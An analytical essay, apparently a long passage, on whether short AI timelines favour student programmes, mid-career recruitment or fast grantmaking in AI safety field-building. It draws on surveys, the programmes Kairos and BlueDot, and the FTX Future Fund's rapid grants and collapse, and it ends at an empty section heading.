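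Another reader, who had started an AI safety club at university, regretted much of the time they spent on it. They thought their direct work had done significantly more good, and suggested that organisers with short timelines consider putting their own careers first. According to the post, organisers have often had the most impactful careers of anyone in these groups. Running a group may have trained them, or groups may attract organisers who would have done well anyway.

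The two to three years are now nearly up. AI cannot yet do 99% of remote jobs, and the years to which Kokotajlo gave a 38% chance of that happening have almost passed. Removing those years and rescaling the rest of his forecast would move his median from the end of 2027 to 2032. But forecasters have since seen two years of fast progress, and in November the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, the deadline is about where the post put it. If the Metaculus date of October 2032 is right, a first-year student who joins a group today could finish a degree and work for about two years before then.

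### What 329 people named as influences

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, describes the results of two similar surveys the team ran in 2020 and 2023. The team surveyed a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of research, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In an open-ended question, the team asked for the four most important influences on their career path, which could be anything from a programme to a partner or their own curiosity.

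In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The table lists some of their answers.

| Influence named in the top four | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
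| ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme for school pupils | 6 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

MATS and Atlas were still new in 2023, so their low numbers are weak evidence about either program. The survey mainly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Bergal warns against treating it as a guide to what works best today.

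The survey also has no comparison group. Suppose a student group has 100 members, and ten of them go on to work on AI risk and name the group as an influence. Without the group, all ten might have gone into finance, or eight of them might have found the field through a book a few months later. Their survey answers would look the same in both cases. The other 90 members would probably not appear in the survey, because it covered people already in the field or close to it.

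Coefficient Giving was also assessing its own grants. As Bergal points out, respondents may have had its grantees in mind because they knew who was asking, and her team found some respondents through field-building organisations. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are unadjusted. The 60% figure is especially hard to interpret because Coefficient Giving funds so many of the field's programmes that a respondent who named any programme was quite likely to name a grantee.

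Even so, 82 people named a student group unprompted. That would be surprising if career choices were too haphazard for programmes to affect, which is the main doubt Bergal wants to answer. The survey is reasonable evidence that groups matter to some people, but it cannot show how many extra people they bring into the field. A better test would be to start groups at some universities before others, in random order, and compare what their students do afterwards.

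### The argument for leaving direct work

Field-builders often rely on what they call the multiplier argument. In Bergal's version, a person can spend a little time on direct work or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles the person's lifetime impact. The argument depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easily they can persuade someone as able as themselves. Bergal offers the survey and a set of career stories as evidence that persuasion often works.

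The argument is framed around a whole lifetime, but it also holds over shorter periods. Suppose that recruiting the friend takes a month and that the friend starts work a year after the recruiting begins. If 30 years remain, the two people together do 1.96 times as much work as the recruiter would have done alone. If only three years remain, they still do 1.64 times as much.

Bergal goes further and argues that many people on the margin of being hired by larger organisations could do more good by founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. Her examples of these larger organisations include Apollo, Redwood, METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. She has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and presents this as her own judgement. She also has a professional stake in field-building, since her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.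 When she joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time between grants for technical research and field-building, and she later moved entirely to field-building because it seemed several times more impactful. She thinks opportunities in technical research have improved a lot since then.

Bergal asked some colleagues and researchers outside field-building for their views. Greenblatt, who expects transformative AI soon, still agreed that people underrate field-building and do too little of it. He would put more emphasis on researchers spending part of their time on it, because he thinks research and field-building support each other. Shlegeris didn't know how many of the people hired by these organisations could run a field-building organisation, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it. Bergal chose whom to ask, so the answers don't show how common this view is.

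Short timelines weaken the case for founding an organisation more than the case for joining one, because a new organisation takes time to set up. Expanding a fellowship is faster than starting one for the same reason.

### How long it takes students to become useful

A reader asked whether AI timelines were a reason to prefer direct work to field-building. The reply was that timelines counted somewhat against programmes for much younger people, such as high-school students, but that most field-building still looked very good on very short timelines, because other people, including some university students, often did useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter added that some high-school students also take less than a year.

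The career stories in Bergal's post include dates, so we can check this. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical research at Coefficient Giving, attended a small workshop on catastrophic risks in 2022. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood. He was useful within weeks of the workshop, but he had already learned practical machine learning at university and met people at Harvard who worked on AI safety.

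Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo took much longer. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He took degrees partly to prepare for safety work and didn't begin research until 2022, but he then founded Apollo within about a year.

Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the few people in these stories whom a programme reached before university. He attended ESPR, a summer programme, at 17 or 18. He finished a three-year degree in 2020 and then did a year of internships in AI safety. He calls the research from his first internship "kind of useless impact wise". He then took a job at Anthropic, his first permanent post, at least four years after ESPR. Student friends and a call with 80,000 Hours had also pushed him towards the field during those years.

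These lead times range from a few weeks to seven years, depending on which influence they are measured from. A funder should measure from when the programme spends its money. By that measure, a workshop for students who already know the subject has a shorter lead time than an introductory group for first-years, partly because a group, a book or a friend has already interested the workshop's students in the subject. If funders supported only workshops and fellowships, these programmes could recruit from the existing supply of interested students for a few years but might then run short. That should matter to a funder planning for 2035, but not to one who is confident that advanced AI will arrive by 2028.

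Bergal chose these stories by looking for people who had entered the field in the past five years and were already doing visibly useful work. The stories leave out students whom the same programmes reached but who are still on their way, so the typical lead time is probably longer than they suggest.

Some programmes mainly bring forward a decision that a person would have made anyway. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that meeting people at Oxford who thought about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. If a group speeds up ten people by six months each, it adds five years of work. As long as all ten would have started before transformative AI arrived, the gain is the same whether it arrives in three years or thirty. Short timelines therefore do little to reduce this part of a group's value.

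### Kairos expands its work with students

Kairos trains and funds the organisers of student groups. When it started in mid-2024, it worried that early-career people would not become useful in time if transformative AI came soon. It estimated that the best people it supported would need one to three years, so it considered a major change of direction. It now estimates five to nine months for the most promising people and has decided to invest more in student groups.

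The new estimate covers a small part of the people Kairos supports. Kairos says in a footnote that this might be the top tenth of participants in SPAR, its remote research programme, and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its programme for student organisers. The estimate doesn't cover ordinary members of the groups that Pathfinder organisers run, though the groups exist for them. Kairos has not published the individual dates.

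An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose ten Pathfinder organisers eventually enter the field, three after seven months and seven after three years.

| Years until transformative AI | Years of work by the three faster entrants | Years of work by the seven slower entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 49 |

If arrival is two years away, all of the benefit comes from the three fast entrants. At five years they provide about half of it, and at ten years a little over a third. A group leader with short timelines should therefore spend more time on the few members who are nearly ready to work, but short timelines are a weaker reason to close the group. The fastest members may also be the most motivated, and so the most likely to enter the field without help. Kairos, however, believes its programmes deserve most of the credit for a large share of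 its successes, because many of the people it counts as successes had no contact with any other AI safety programme and because it surveys participants before and after.

The lead time has also fallen because people take greater risks. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, and mentions students who drop out of university and professionals who leave well-paid jobs to retrain. A student who leaves two years before graduating can work for up to two more years before transformative AI arrives. If that takes 20 years, the student may spend most of a career without the degree, which could rule out some policy and academic jobs. Taking a semester or a year off, as Nadeau and others did, gives up much less.

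Coefficient Giving has paid for most of the growth. In July 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it handed its funding of AI safety student groups over to Kairos, which merged the grants with its own mentoring in Pathfinder. In the second half of 2026, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. By then, Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and SPAR had received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos had grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12, and it planned to reach 18 by the end of the year.

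Part of the money will go to regional organisers, new groups at leading universities and more short workshops. Kairos considers workshops the best way it knows to move people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work on it. It expected to run six between June and November, each with about 30 people.

About 80 past participants in Kairos's programmes now have full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, by its own conservative count. If the next two years produced only another 80, the $50 million grant would come to $625,000 per person, including those who would have entered the field anyway. Kairos therefore needs much better results than in the past to justify the grant, though the money also funds work that a count of jobs would miss, such as an incubator for new organisations. One reader of the announcement warned that Kairos might be growing too quickly and taking on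 too many new directions at once. A short deadline leaves it less time to correct such mistakes.

Kairos has moved in almost the opposite direction from the 2025 advice to favour graduate students. Its reasoning holds up if its lead times have fallen as much as it thinks, because a student who needs seven months can contribute even if transformative AI arrives in early 2028. Forethought judges that student outreach loses much of its value if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, and this still applies to students who need longer. Kairos could show which group is larger by publishing when each person who joined in a given semester did so and when, if ever, they started their first safety job. It is already building a shared database of participants and job applicants for field-building organisations, and hopes to use it to track results.

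### Programmes for school pupils

School programmes are the hardest to justify if timelines are short, and one of them, the Atlas Fellowship, has closed partly because of AI progress. Atlas brought pupils to California for 11 days and gave them scholarships of $10,000. In 2022 it had 111 fellows from 18 countries. By July of that year it had received $5 million from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page.

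In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a co-founder gave three reasons for closing the programme. Funders were unlikely to support the hundreds of places a year he had hoped for, the programme had helped its fellows less than he initially hoped, and, with AI advancing rapidly, he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves. The last reason can apply to any field-building programme, however short its lead time, because it concerns the best use of the staff's time. He did not claim that the pupils would finish their education too late to help.

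Non-Trivial, an online research programme for people aged 14 to 20, survived the loss of its main funder. In its review of 2024, it accepted that participants typically need several years before they can help with important problems. It also reported an unexpected funding gap after Good Ventures, the foundation that gives through Open Philanthropy, stopped supporting high-school programmes. Good Ventures said in its general announcement that its decision to leave several areas did not reflect the value of the work. Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker for Non-Trivial also thought the programme met its standard for cost-effectiveness. According to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* (2025), the programme received a two-year exit grant of $916,374 in April 2025. Timelines may have played a part in the withdrawal, but neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy gave them as a reason.

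Non-Trivial has since moved under the same charity as Leaf, which runs online courses for teenagers, and Carina Initiatives has become the main funder of both. In 2026, the two had graduated 125 research fellows and 684 course participants by autumn, and they plan to reach 1,600 students in their main programmes over the next year. Both still recruit teenagers, and neither has shrunk or raised its entry age in response to short timelines.

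Some alumni of Non-Trivial and Leaf have moved quickly. The two programmes have tracked more than 500 alumni and report that over 40 have worked, held a fellowship or organised a group with an organisation in effective altruism or AI safety. The organisations listed include MATS, SPAR and Redwood, but also student groups and charities unrelated to AI. Non-Trivial's first fellowship was in 2022, so any of its alumni who already do safety research took at most four years to get there. A lead time of four years would reduce the invented school programme's break-even horizon from 6.4 years to 4.4. Most pupils will take longer, and many will choose problems other than AI, which Non-Trivial encourages if that is what interests them.

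These programmes are also cheap. Non-Trivial spent about $300,000 on its two 2026 programmes, which recorded 542 completions, though some students may have done both. If the programmes produced just two additional AI safety researchers, each would cost $150,000, the same as the stipend and computing costs in the MATS example. But the school pupils would start work several years later, so the low number needed only helps if there is time to wait for them.

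Parents contributed about $104,000 to Leaf's winter and summer courses in 2026, which more than covered the direct costs of running them, although about 40% of the winter students paid nothing. Closing the courses would free some staff time but very little money for faster programmes.

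## Recruiting experienced people

People with ten or twenty years of work experience can skip most of the training that makes student programmes slow. A former government official knows how a bill becomes law and whom to contact about it, and someone who has run a department can manage staff from the first week. Both would still have to learn about AI safety, but several people who run organisations in the field told interviewers in 2026 that a competent senior professional can learn enough in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop.

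Experienced recruits have fewer working years ahead of them, but this matters little if transformative AI is close. Suppose a 50-year-old manager starts work in the field after six months, does 2 units of work a year and retires in 15 years. A new graduate starts after a year, does half a unit a year for four years while learning, and then also does 2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Years until transformative AI | Work done by the manager | Work done by the graduate |
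|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 12 |
| 18.5 | 29 | 29 |
| 25 | 29 | 42 |

The manager is the better recruit unless transformative AI is more than 18 years away. The comparison assumes that the manager finds a job within six months, but many experienced people who want to work on AI safety do not find one that quickly.

### What the field's leaders want

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on AI and other catastrophic risks. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed those who were coming, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2030.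 Some would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work.

Given those dates, a student who starts work in mid-2029 has about four years until the median, and a roughly one in four chance of having at most about a year. An experienced person who moves into AI safety in 2027 has two more years in either case.

The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and 58 people chose up to three each. The top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Contacts and a professional reputation, which new graduates have little of, probably matter more in the top four than in technical research.

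In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that a lack of talent limits the field more than a lack of money. One survey respondent argued that recruiting experienced people is much more important than recruiting juniors, because they can start and lead competent organisations and persuade other experienced people they know to join. The respondent also thought that most existing fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies.

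A commenter named Jan objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who already shared a set of views, asked them to read memos by prominent members of the group, and then reported that leaders agreed. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on these risks. An organiser accepted his description of the guest list, but thought many people had answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the main group, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

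The selection affects the two results differently. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so the survey is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive and better evidence of when these leaders expect it. The agreement about talent comes from the memos, and the organisers did not count how many made the point. Many attendees also run organisations that hire, so they see a shortage of people when they cannot fill a post, even though applicants for that post may see a shortage of jobs.

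### Why employers are so selective

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS carried out the hiring interviews mentioned earlier, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He explains how the shortage of supervisors leads employers with money for new staff to turn good people away. Once an organisation's senior researchers have as many juniors as they can supervise well, it can hire only people who need very little supervision. It also has to avoid hiring mistakes, so it relies on the evidence it trusts most, which is having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who has.

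Employers' caution should favour experienced people, who need less supervision, but it also works against those who come from other fields. A candidate with twenty years in industry may know nobody whose recommendation an AI safety employer would recognise, while a 24-year-old who has just finished a fellowship has a mentor the employer knows.

Teichman found that the main gap in governance was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and they cannot learn much of this from reading. A former official already knows it. But Teichman did fewer interviews in governance than in technical work, and he describes the whole report as a summary of impressions. A reader who asked how well its 2024 predecessor, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, had predicted demand was told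 that nobody had formally checked.

Employers can also make better use of their supervisors by giving part of the supervision to research managers. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, describes the job as keeping fellows productive, talking with fellows and their mentors, and helping them communicate with each other.

Fellows estimate that this help lets them get 18% more done. With about six fellows per manager, that would be roughly the output of one extra fellow. Filan, who was writing partly to attract applicants for the job, thinks it plausible but not obvious that these estimates can be taken at face value. Even a smaller gain would be useful if mentors are the bottleneck, because an extra fellow would take up a mentor's time, while a research manager may save some.

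Research management could suit mid-career scientists. Research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects, and Filan's colleague Jeffrey Heninger had worked on nuclear fusion and taught physics to undergraduates. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek writes that good research managers don't need to be great researchers, but that employers find them particularly hard to hire. People who run organisations disagree about how well people without a research background can do the job. One told interviewers that a strong project manager without that background would struggle, and another said that such a person could learn the context within weeks.

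### Workshops, courses and grants

Most fellowships do not suit people with established careers. As *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out, they would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme, with no guarantee of work afterwards. The post proposes that organisers look for people with strong track records and invite them to a weekend workshop, instead of waiting for them to apply. It suggests that the workshop and a week's reading could teach them enough about AI safety to begin.

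An event called Praxis tried this with champion debaters. The organisers used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. Participants read some material beforehand, including *AI 2027*, then spent two days in talks and discussions with people from the field. The organisers were still helping interested participants apply for jobs when the post appeared, so it was too early to count results.

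One reader liked the event mainly as a way to spread ideas among debaters, and worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy. The reader also doubted that a weekend allows enough guidance for people to learn to see AI safety from several points of view.

BlueDot has tested several programme lengths. Its standard courses take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks, so people can keep their jobs. BlueDot's *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Participants read about AI capabilities and risks, argued for assigned positions and drafted memos on their career options. Some already worked in the field, which would make it hard to tell from participants' later jobs how much newcomers had gained. BlueDot's *Programs* also lists a full-time fellowship in San Francisco from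 1 February to 26 March 2027, advertised as "years of AI safety context in eight weeks". The fellowship covers flights, housing and food, but eight weeks away from home will still rule out many people with jobs or children.

BlueDot claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It has more than 10,000 alumni, so if the figure applied to all of them, about 2,500 would have found such roles. Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot, said in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well, so the 25% must cover only some graduates or include many jobs outside AI safety, such as in biosecurity.

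BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay people between $20,000 and $200,000 to work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. The application takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. If every recipient moved into one of these fields but half would have done so without a grant, each additional person would cost about $126,000, close to the $150,000 in the MATS example. A funder most needs to know how many of the 84 recipients now have jobs in the field.

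Recipients cannot keep even a part-time job, and they have to show that they have already started moving into AI safety, for example through research or writing. Someone who has only attended a weekend workshop would probably need to spend a few more months of evenings and weekends on such work first. BlueDot does not generally fund master's degrees or doctorates, because it thinks most people have a more direct route.

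Coefficient Giving has supported similar moves. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it gave examples of people it might fund, such as a management consultant who spends three months exploring options and applying for jobs, and a professor who takes a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute to AI safety. Experienced people who take this time may need nearly as long as an engineer on the usual one-year route, but they still save the years a junior entrant would need to gain the same experience.

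Experienced people can also get career advice from organisations such as Successif, Consultants for Impact and High Impact Professionals. Zurek thinks nobody has yet found a way to reach experienced people on the scale that university groups reach students.

Policy fellowships are one route into government work, though Zurek found that at least a few leave places empty. American posts often require living in Washington, and work on EU policy usually means moving to Brussels. Teichman's interviewees wanted programmes to place fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks instead of giving them separate policy projects, so that fellows would meet the people they need to know.

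### What happens when experienced people apply

Interviews from 2026 with 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, or had recently done so, suggest that many find it very difficult. The interviewees came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other fields, and had 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen called the switch the most complicated career move they had made. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

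Slow hiring was one obstacle. A senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know what they had submitted.

Employers also had trouble judging experience from outside the field. Three organisations admitted this, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Someone with about 15 years in digital products met organisations that could not think of a use for those skills. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, commented on the interviews that several people in AI safety had described former government employees as too rigid and rule-bound. The commenter replied that public-health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little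 information.

Seven of the 18 came to feel they could not keep trying. Five had put their energy into their own projects, such as a consultancy. Karen Maria Alston, commenting on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), described a similar path and was struck by how much persistence people need just to get started.

These accounts probably overstate how often people fail. Most interviewees came forward after reading the interviewers' earlier article about hiring problems, and people who had moved easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, so the interviews give no success rate.

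One employer reported receiving 670 applications for a single post. Some candidates had used AI to write CVs that matched the job description perfectly, then could not discuss the experience they listed. In one organisation's work trials, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. Employers therefore have some reason to distrust a good CV, but using work trials is a better response than favouring people they already know.

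### Calling for people faster than jobs appear

Organisations in the field have spent at least a year asking experienced people to join, and many have responded. But if the field adds only 200 to 1,200 jobs a year, as estimated earlier, most of the new arrivals are competing with one another and with fellowship graduates. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* pointed out that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants can hire the best one, but some of the others who would have done the job about as well will give up and find work in other fields.

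When a job has several good applicants, one more adds little. A hiring manager told the interviewers that at least 20 candidates in each round seemed qualified to go further. If a 21st candidate is slightly better than the best of them and gets the job, the field gains only the difference between the two. The 21st candidate may have spent hundreds of hours applying. A campaign that attracts thousands of such people could look very successful by number of applications but add almost nothing to the work done before transformative AI arrives.

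Experienced people are worth much more if they make it possible to employ others. A researcher who can supervise three juniors creates room for three jobs, a good head of operations may let an organisation expand, and founders can also create jobs. Recruiters should therefore ask for the skills whose shortage limits hiring, and tell people with other skills how long their job search is likely to take.

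Very fast growth would need many more supervisors. BlueDot has written that the field should grow from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030. If the field has 2,500 people at the end of 2026, it would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year until the end of 2030. Even if nobody left, about 60% of its members at the end of each year would have joined in the previous 12 months. The field could not pair each newcomer with an experienced safety researcher, so a large share would have to arrive already able to manage themselves and others.

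### Experience or commitment

Zurek has heard that employers filling senior operations posts often have to choose between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". By "aligned" she means committed to reducing risks from AI. Employers disagree about whether experience or commitment matters more. Some think people can learn about the field later but a lack of commitment is hard to fix. Others think anyone willing to apply at the salaries on offer has already shown commitment.

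Some of the obstacles may be useful. A reader of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* was reluctant to remove them all, because someone who keeps going despite them is probably committed, but accepted that family responsibilities can stop even very committed people. Unpaid projects and long searches also favour people with savings. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to assess values but tested how well candidates knew the community, such as which events they had attended. A committed newcomer could easily fail these questions, and someone who had learned the right vocabulary could pass.

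The reader thought the strongest reason to relax these standards was a belief that AI will soon begin to improve itself rapidly. In that case it might be worth accepting long-term damage to the community to get more work done now, but people should make that choice deliberately. Ord's warning that a fast-growing movement may lose its values applies here, although some of the damage would take years to appear.

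An invented example shows how the time left before transformative AI affects the choice between careful and quick hiring. A careful search takes eight months and finds someone 5% better than a quick search would. A quick search takes one month but leads to a bad hire a quarter of the time. When it does, the employer loses six months before noticing and then has to start a careful search. With three years left, the quick search yields the equivalent of about 32 months of work on average and the careful search about 29. With 15 years left, the careful search yields slightly more, about 181 months against 178.

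The result also depends on how much harm a bad hire does. If each one undid more than about nine months of colleagues' work, the careful search would be better even with three years left. An uncommitted accountant who keeps the accounts well does very little harm. But an uncommitted person who chooses which research to fund, or who learns about safety and then moves into capabilities work, can do a lot of damage within months. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to put experience first in jobs with clear tasks and a committed manager, but not in jobs that set an organisation's direction.

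Employers can learn something about both qualities by working with people before hiring them. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer programme, though participants would finish less research. Someone with a job and a family may also find four weeks' leave easier to arrange than a three-month fellowship.

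## Spending fast and building to last: the FTX Future Fund and later organisations

Funders also have to choose between speed and care, and they can start whole programmes in a hurry. The FTX Future Fund chose speed in 2022, committing about $132 million in four months. It collapsed along with its donor's company before the end of the year, but much of the damage that followed had little to do with how fast it had made grants.

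### Reasons to move fast

Organisers recruit nobody while they plan a programme, and this delay loses a larger share of the programme's potential work when little time is left. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme brings in ten people a year, spread evenly, and each starts useful work a year after joining. If transformative AI is four years away, a programme that starts today yields 45 years of work, and one that starts after six months of planning yields about 31. The planning has to make the programme 44% better to make up for the delay. If transformative AI is 15 years away, an improvement of 8% is enough.

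Starting early also gives growth more time to compound, though this adds little over three years. Careful plans can go out of date before anyone uses them, as Lintz thought many AI governance plans had by early 2025.

Bergal adds that programmes and events can have a sizeable effect on careers without being exceptionally good, though she does not think this is true of written material. She guesses, based on anecdotes, that meeting others at the same stage makes people take seriously a career change they had only thought about in the abstract. If she is right, a rough workshop next month may do more good than a polished one next year.

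The field may also soon have much more money. Staff at Anthropic own shares, and people in AI safety expect some of them to donate heavily once they can sell. In spring 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would list its shares before the end of March 2027. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that a listing would probably bring in far more money than the field is ready to manage. A reader of Bergal's post concluded that field-building should start at once, because good people and projects will be scarcer than money once the donations arrive. With a lead time of one year, people would have to start training in early 2027 to use that money in early 2028.

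### How the Future Fund sped up its grants

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the Future Fund's money. When the fund announced its launch in late February 2022, it promised at least $100 million in grants that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its team of four would run "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give away money on a large scale.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund made 262 grants and investments in its first four months, using three methods.

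| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Part that went to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting: outsiders chose the recipients | 168 | $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Grants that staff found themselves | 25 | $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |

Regranting was the fund's fastest way of making grants. It started with 21 regrantors, whose budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, according to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022). By April there were more than 100, some with as little as $100,000. When a regrantor recommended a grant, staff checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest but otherwise expected to approve it, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were, judging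 quality partly by whether it later funded the same projects itself. By June, more than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more.

Speed clearly mattered in one case. A regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund the student to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm, which he would probably have taken if the decision had taken a month.

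Many of the AI grants also paid for training. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer programme in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students, or about $4,900 per student if every place was filled. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. The fund also gave $1.5 million for alignment research in Cornell's mathematics department and $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. Another $34 million went to the effective altruism movement, including about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports student groups and runs conferences.

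The 119 grants under $50,000 came to only $2 million. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up over four fifths of the money, and staff had found many of those themselves, without using regranting or the open call. Those two methods, which the fund was testing, together accounted for about $58 million, or 44% of the total.

### What the staff learned in four months

Future Fund staff were most pleased with regranting. Most of the regrants went to opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about, and each dollar granted took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of these grants, by value, without giving the regrantors much benefit of the doubt.

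The open call went worse. More than 1,700 applications arrived in three weeks, and staff decided on most of them within about two weeks, but the work took roughly twice as long as they had hoped. They had wanted to attract founders from outside effective altruism but attracted few. One commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a proposal. Another, who had followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

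These are the staff's own impressions, formed before most projects had produced anything. A reader suggested it would be better to compare, after a few years, projects that had fallen just above and just below the funding cut-off, and to compare regrantors' results, since the fund had partly randomised who received a budget. Staff planned a systematic review once the regranting trial ended in the autumn, but the fund no longer existed by mid-November.

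### What happened to the grantees

The fund's total had reached $160 million by September, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

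Five months later, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reported that some researchers had never received their money and others were trying to return it before a court could order them to. A doctoral student at Cambridge had dropped out when his funding fell through, according to MalaysiaNow's version of the story (2023). FTX's new managers had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims against recipients, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Even people who had already spent their grants might therefore have to repay them.

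The managers recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX group, not only the Future Fund. Some people who had received less than $50,000 also got letters asking them to return the money. BERI, a charity that supports academic research on existential risk, returned all its FTX money. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the managers also looked into $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

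Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid back $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX. It said in a reply to habryka in *Habryka's Quick takes* that it had already secured the money and that its projects would not have to contribute anything beyond what had come from FTX. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million by the time FTX collapsed. It offered FTX's managers a large part of its remaining assets, and they refused without making a counter-offer.

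Several of the best-known recipients in or near AI safety are still running.

| Recipient | From the Future Fund by June 2022 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $15 million | Expanding its grantmaking team in 2026 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | About $14 million | Still running in 2026 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Closed in 2023 |
| Lightcone | $2 million | Still runs LessWrong |
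| Non-Trivial | $1 million | Still running, with a different main funder |
| Manifold | $1 million (an investment) | Still running in 2026 |

This is a poor guide to how the average grantee fared, because large organisations could look for other donors and individuals often could not. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees working in its own areas to apply for help. Besides its grants to organisations, it gave $753,162 to support individuals through a career change. It had also warned that if FTX's money disappeared, it would have to raise its standard for grants because more projects would be competing for them. The collapse therefore also hurt organisations that had never taken FTX money.

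### The fraud, the single donor and the speed

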